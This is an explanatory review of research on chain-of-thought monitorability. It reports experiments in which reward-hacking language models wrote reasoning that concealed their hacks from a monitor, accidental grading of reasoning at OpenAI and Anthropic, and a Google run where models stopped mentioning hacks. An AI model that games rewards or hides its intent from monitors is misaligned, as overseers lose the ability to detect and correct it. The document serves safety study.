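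The training method's arithmetic helps explain why this habit survived. As in DeepSeek's GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which here is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts exceed the word limit and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The two long attempts each get an advantage of 0.75 and the others each get −0.25, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight traces begin with the same reminder to stay within the limit, the adjustments to that reminder cancel out. Training makes long answers more probable, but the rewards don't discourage the model from writing the reminder.

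In some training runs on the programming task, the two gpt-oss models reduced their reasoning to short phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor no useful information. In others, they drafted the whole program in their reasoning, so the monitor could find the bugs.

Yan and Hewitt also gave reasoning from the hacking models to the original, untrained models and let them write the answers. On the word limit task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about 90% of the time, which they rarely did on their own, partly because some traces listed many topics to cover. So the reasoning influenced the answers, even though the monitor usually found nothing wrong with it. The tests of altered reasoning measured whether the answer depends on the written steps, but that dependence doesn't guarantee that a reader can see what the model is doing.

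The result did not depend on the contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitorability score on that task went from 0.21 to 0.19. The score fell for two models but rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose longer lists of topics gave the monitor a clue that a long answer was coming.

These hacks were unusually easy to do without discussing them. A model doesn't need a plan to write too much or to favour one company's responses, whereas a complicated hack might require visible reasoning. On the word limit and programming tasks, models earned no reward for doing the task correctly, while a faulty test in ordinary training usually rewards honest solutions as well as hacks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often models hack in practice. Since the monitor couldn't see the answers, the 18% isn't an estimate of how many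 hacks would escape a full review. For example, a program that counts words would catch every hack on the word limit task.

### Describing the reward in the prompt

If models discuss what is in their prompt, describing the actual reward there should lead them to discuss it too. Yan and Hewitt used this idea to build a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance.

During the original training, a program regularly collects the model's attempts at 50 prompts, along with their rewards. It picks the five prompts with the most varied rewards. Another language model reads the attempts at those five prompts and writes eight guesses about what earns a high reward. The program adds each guess to the untrained model's prompt and keeps the guess that raises that model's reward the most.

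Training then starts again from the untrained model, with the chosen description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The program removes the description from the prompt when it updates the model, so the model learns to mention the reward without it. In early trials with the description in every prompt, nearly every trace mentioned the reward, whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so training had no signal to reinforce the mention, just as it had none to discourage the reminder about the word limit.

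After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks instead of 18%. The table shows the hacking rate of the models with the flawed reward, and the monitorability score, before and after the training.

| Task | Hack rate before | Hack rate after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Judging | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Programming | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

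The models still hacked most of the time, but now they first wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution". The small gain on the programming task is partly due to the scoring. A program that fails all ten tests doesn't count as a hack, so a monitor that correctly recognises an attempt to write bad code loses points if the code fails every test. The programming score rose from 0.17 to 0.82 on a different measure, which tested whether the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on.

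The remedy also caused false alarms, especially on the judging task. The descriptions for the control models said that the reward favoured equal scores regardless of quality. The models repeated this in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged them although they had trained on the intended reward. The flags had some basis, because the description was accurate. People had liked both responses in every pair equally, so a model could earn the full reward without reading either one.

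A developer might find the descriptions more useful than the second round of training. According to one, the programming reward was effectively inverted, which is a good reason to fix the reward before training anything else on it. But the descriptions can be wrong. Two of those for the programming controls described the grader as favoring familiar-looking solutions, when all it did was run ten tests.

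### Graders that saw the reasoning at OpenAI

Yan and Hewitt deliberately excluded the reasoning from the reward. Two companies that intended to do the same found that they had sometimes failed.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that during reinforcement learning, graders had received the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The graders were language models that scored attempts, and their scores affected the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training.

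OpenAI shared a draft of its report with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the tests for harm:

- OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
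- The models' monitorability score, the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the monitorability score was unaffected. It didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning deliberately. Various amounts of training failed to change the properties it looked at, and all but one of these experiments exposed more attempts than the training of any affected model had.

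OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the 1.5% of attempts that the affected grader sees, and the grader marks it down only for those. The penalty would then affect 15 in every million attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) A comparison of graders could easily miss such a small effect, and the monitorability score might not change. But over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a perhaps 3% chance that the accident suppressed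 something of this kind.

Whether such weak pressure matters depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer guessed that a run might involve ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected attempts, 1.5 billion tokens would still be under pressure, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI's deliberate experiments address this question better than published work does, but they looked at other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. A habit of mentioning bad goals could be more sensitive to such pressure.

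Even in this scenario, the reviewer expects that if the model attempted a harmful action, its reasoning would probably show it. The greater harm would be the loss of earlier evidence that the model had bad goals. Accepting this conclusion also requires some trust in OpenAI, because parts of the company's case rest on evidence it didn't share, though it added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

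### Exposure at Anthropic

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to approve of it. The error affected training on office work, on operating a computer through its graphical interface, and on a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same error.

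Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems equally well when its reasoning was replaced with a paraphrase, so the model did not depend on a code hidden in the exact wording. This is reassuring about the reasoning the model writes, but it doesn't rule out that the model leaves some of its reasoning out. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning.

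Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is much more critical than the review of OpenAI, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after an earlier, separate error. That error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

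The larger exposure would have been easy to find. The essay suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of seeing at least one in that sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%. An automatic test could check more episodes by changing only the reasoning in an attempt and seeing whether the reward changes. The essay estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks, though it describes its account of what happened inside the company as speculation.

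Redwood Research also credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models did not rely much on readable reasoning. The same essay praises OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but that praise turned out to be premature.

Neither company demonstrated that its accident had made a model's reasoning less informative. Google has reported a case where letting the reasoning affect the reward did seem to have this effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run of this kind that was not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at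 the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

### Leaving reasoning ungraded and rewarding correct steps

A strict policy of leaving reasoning ungraded would rule out much of the training described in earlier sections, including PURE and *FaithMed*, which both improved models by scoring their reasoning steps. Unlike a penalty for disapproved thoughts, however, a reward for correct steps is connected to doing the task properly. If a checker rewards 12 × 8 = 96 and penalises 12 × 8 = 86, the model can get more reward by multiplying correctly, which also makes the right final answer more likely.

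*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* generalises this point. When the rewards for the reasoning and the answer agree, training can reinforce reasoning that is both useful and transparent. Problems arise when the two rewards conflict. The researchers classified pairs of rewards in advance and tested them on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking coin flips. Their classification predicted how monitorable the reasoning would be after training.

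This makes step rewards safest where a program or a careful expert can check correctness, as in arithmetic. This protection is weaker for learned scorers, which models have gamed, and it hardly applies to preference models like those that received the reasoning of Anthropic's models as input. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the learned model that scored safety received both the reasoning and the answer too.

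Developers can also use step labels without rewarding or penalizing the model's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues, for example, used step scores only to choose among finished solutions. Developers can also grade the steps of a worked solution in the final response and leave the reasoning before it ungraded, but then mistakes in that reasoning get no direct correction.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose going further and training the reasoning to be informative. Their objective maximises the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, so that reading one reveals more about the other. It doesn't require anyone to label thoughts as good or bad. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this training restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and it also helped models whose reasoning was intact. It may not work for behaviour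 that never varies. If a model exceeds the word limit every time, its reasoning can't reduce any uncertainty about whether it will, so the objective gives it no direct incentive to mention this in its reasoning.

Not grading the reasoning is probably still a sensible default, since a developer may not notice that a reward conflicts with honest reasoning until it has already done harm. But it isn't enough, because Yan and Hewitt's models learned to hack without saying so even when only their answers earned rewards. Models can also pick up habits from older models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and that chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks influences like these may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too narrowly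 on such accidents.

Recent models can also solve harder problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves less for people to read or correct. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence of a broader decline in monitorability. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's researchers expect this to continue, because they found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down.
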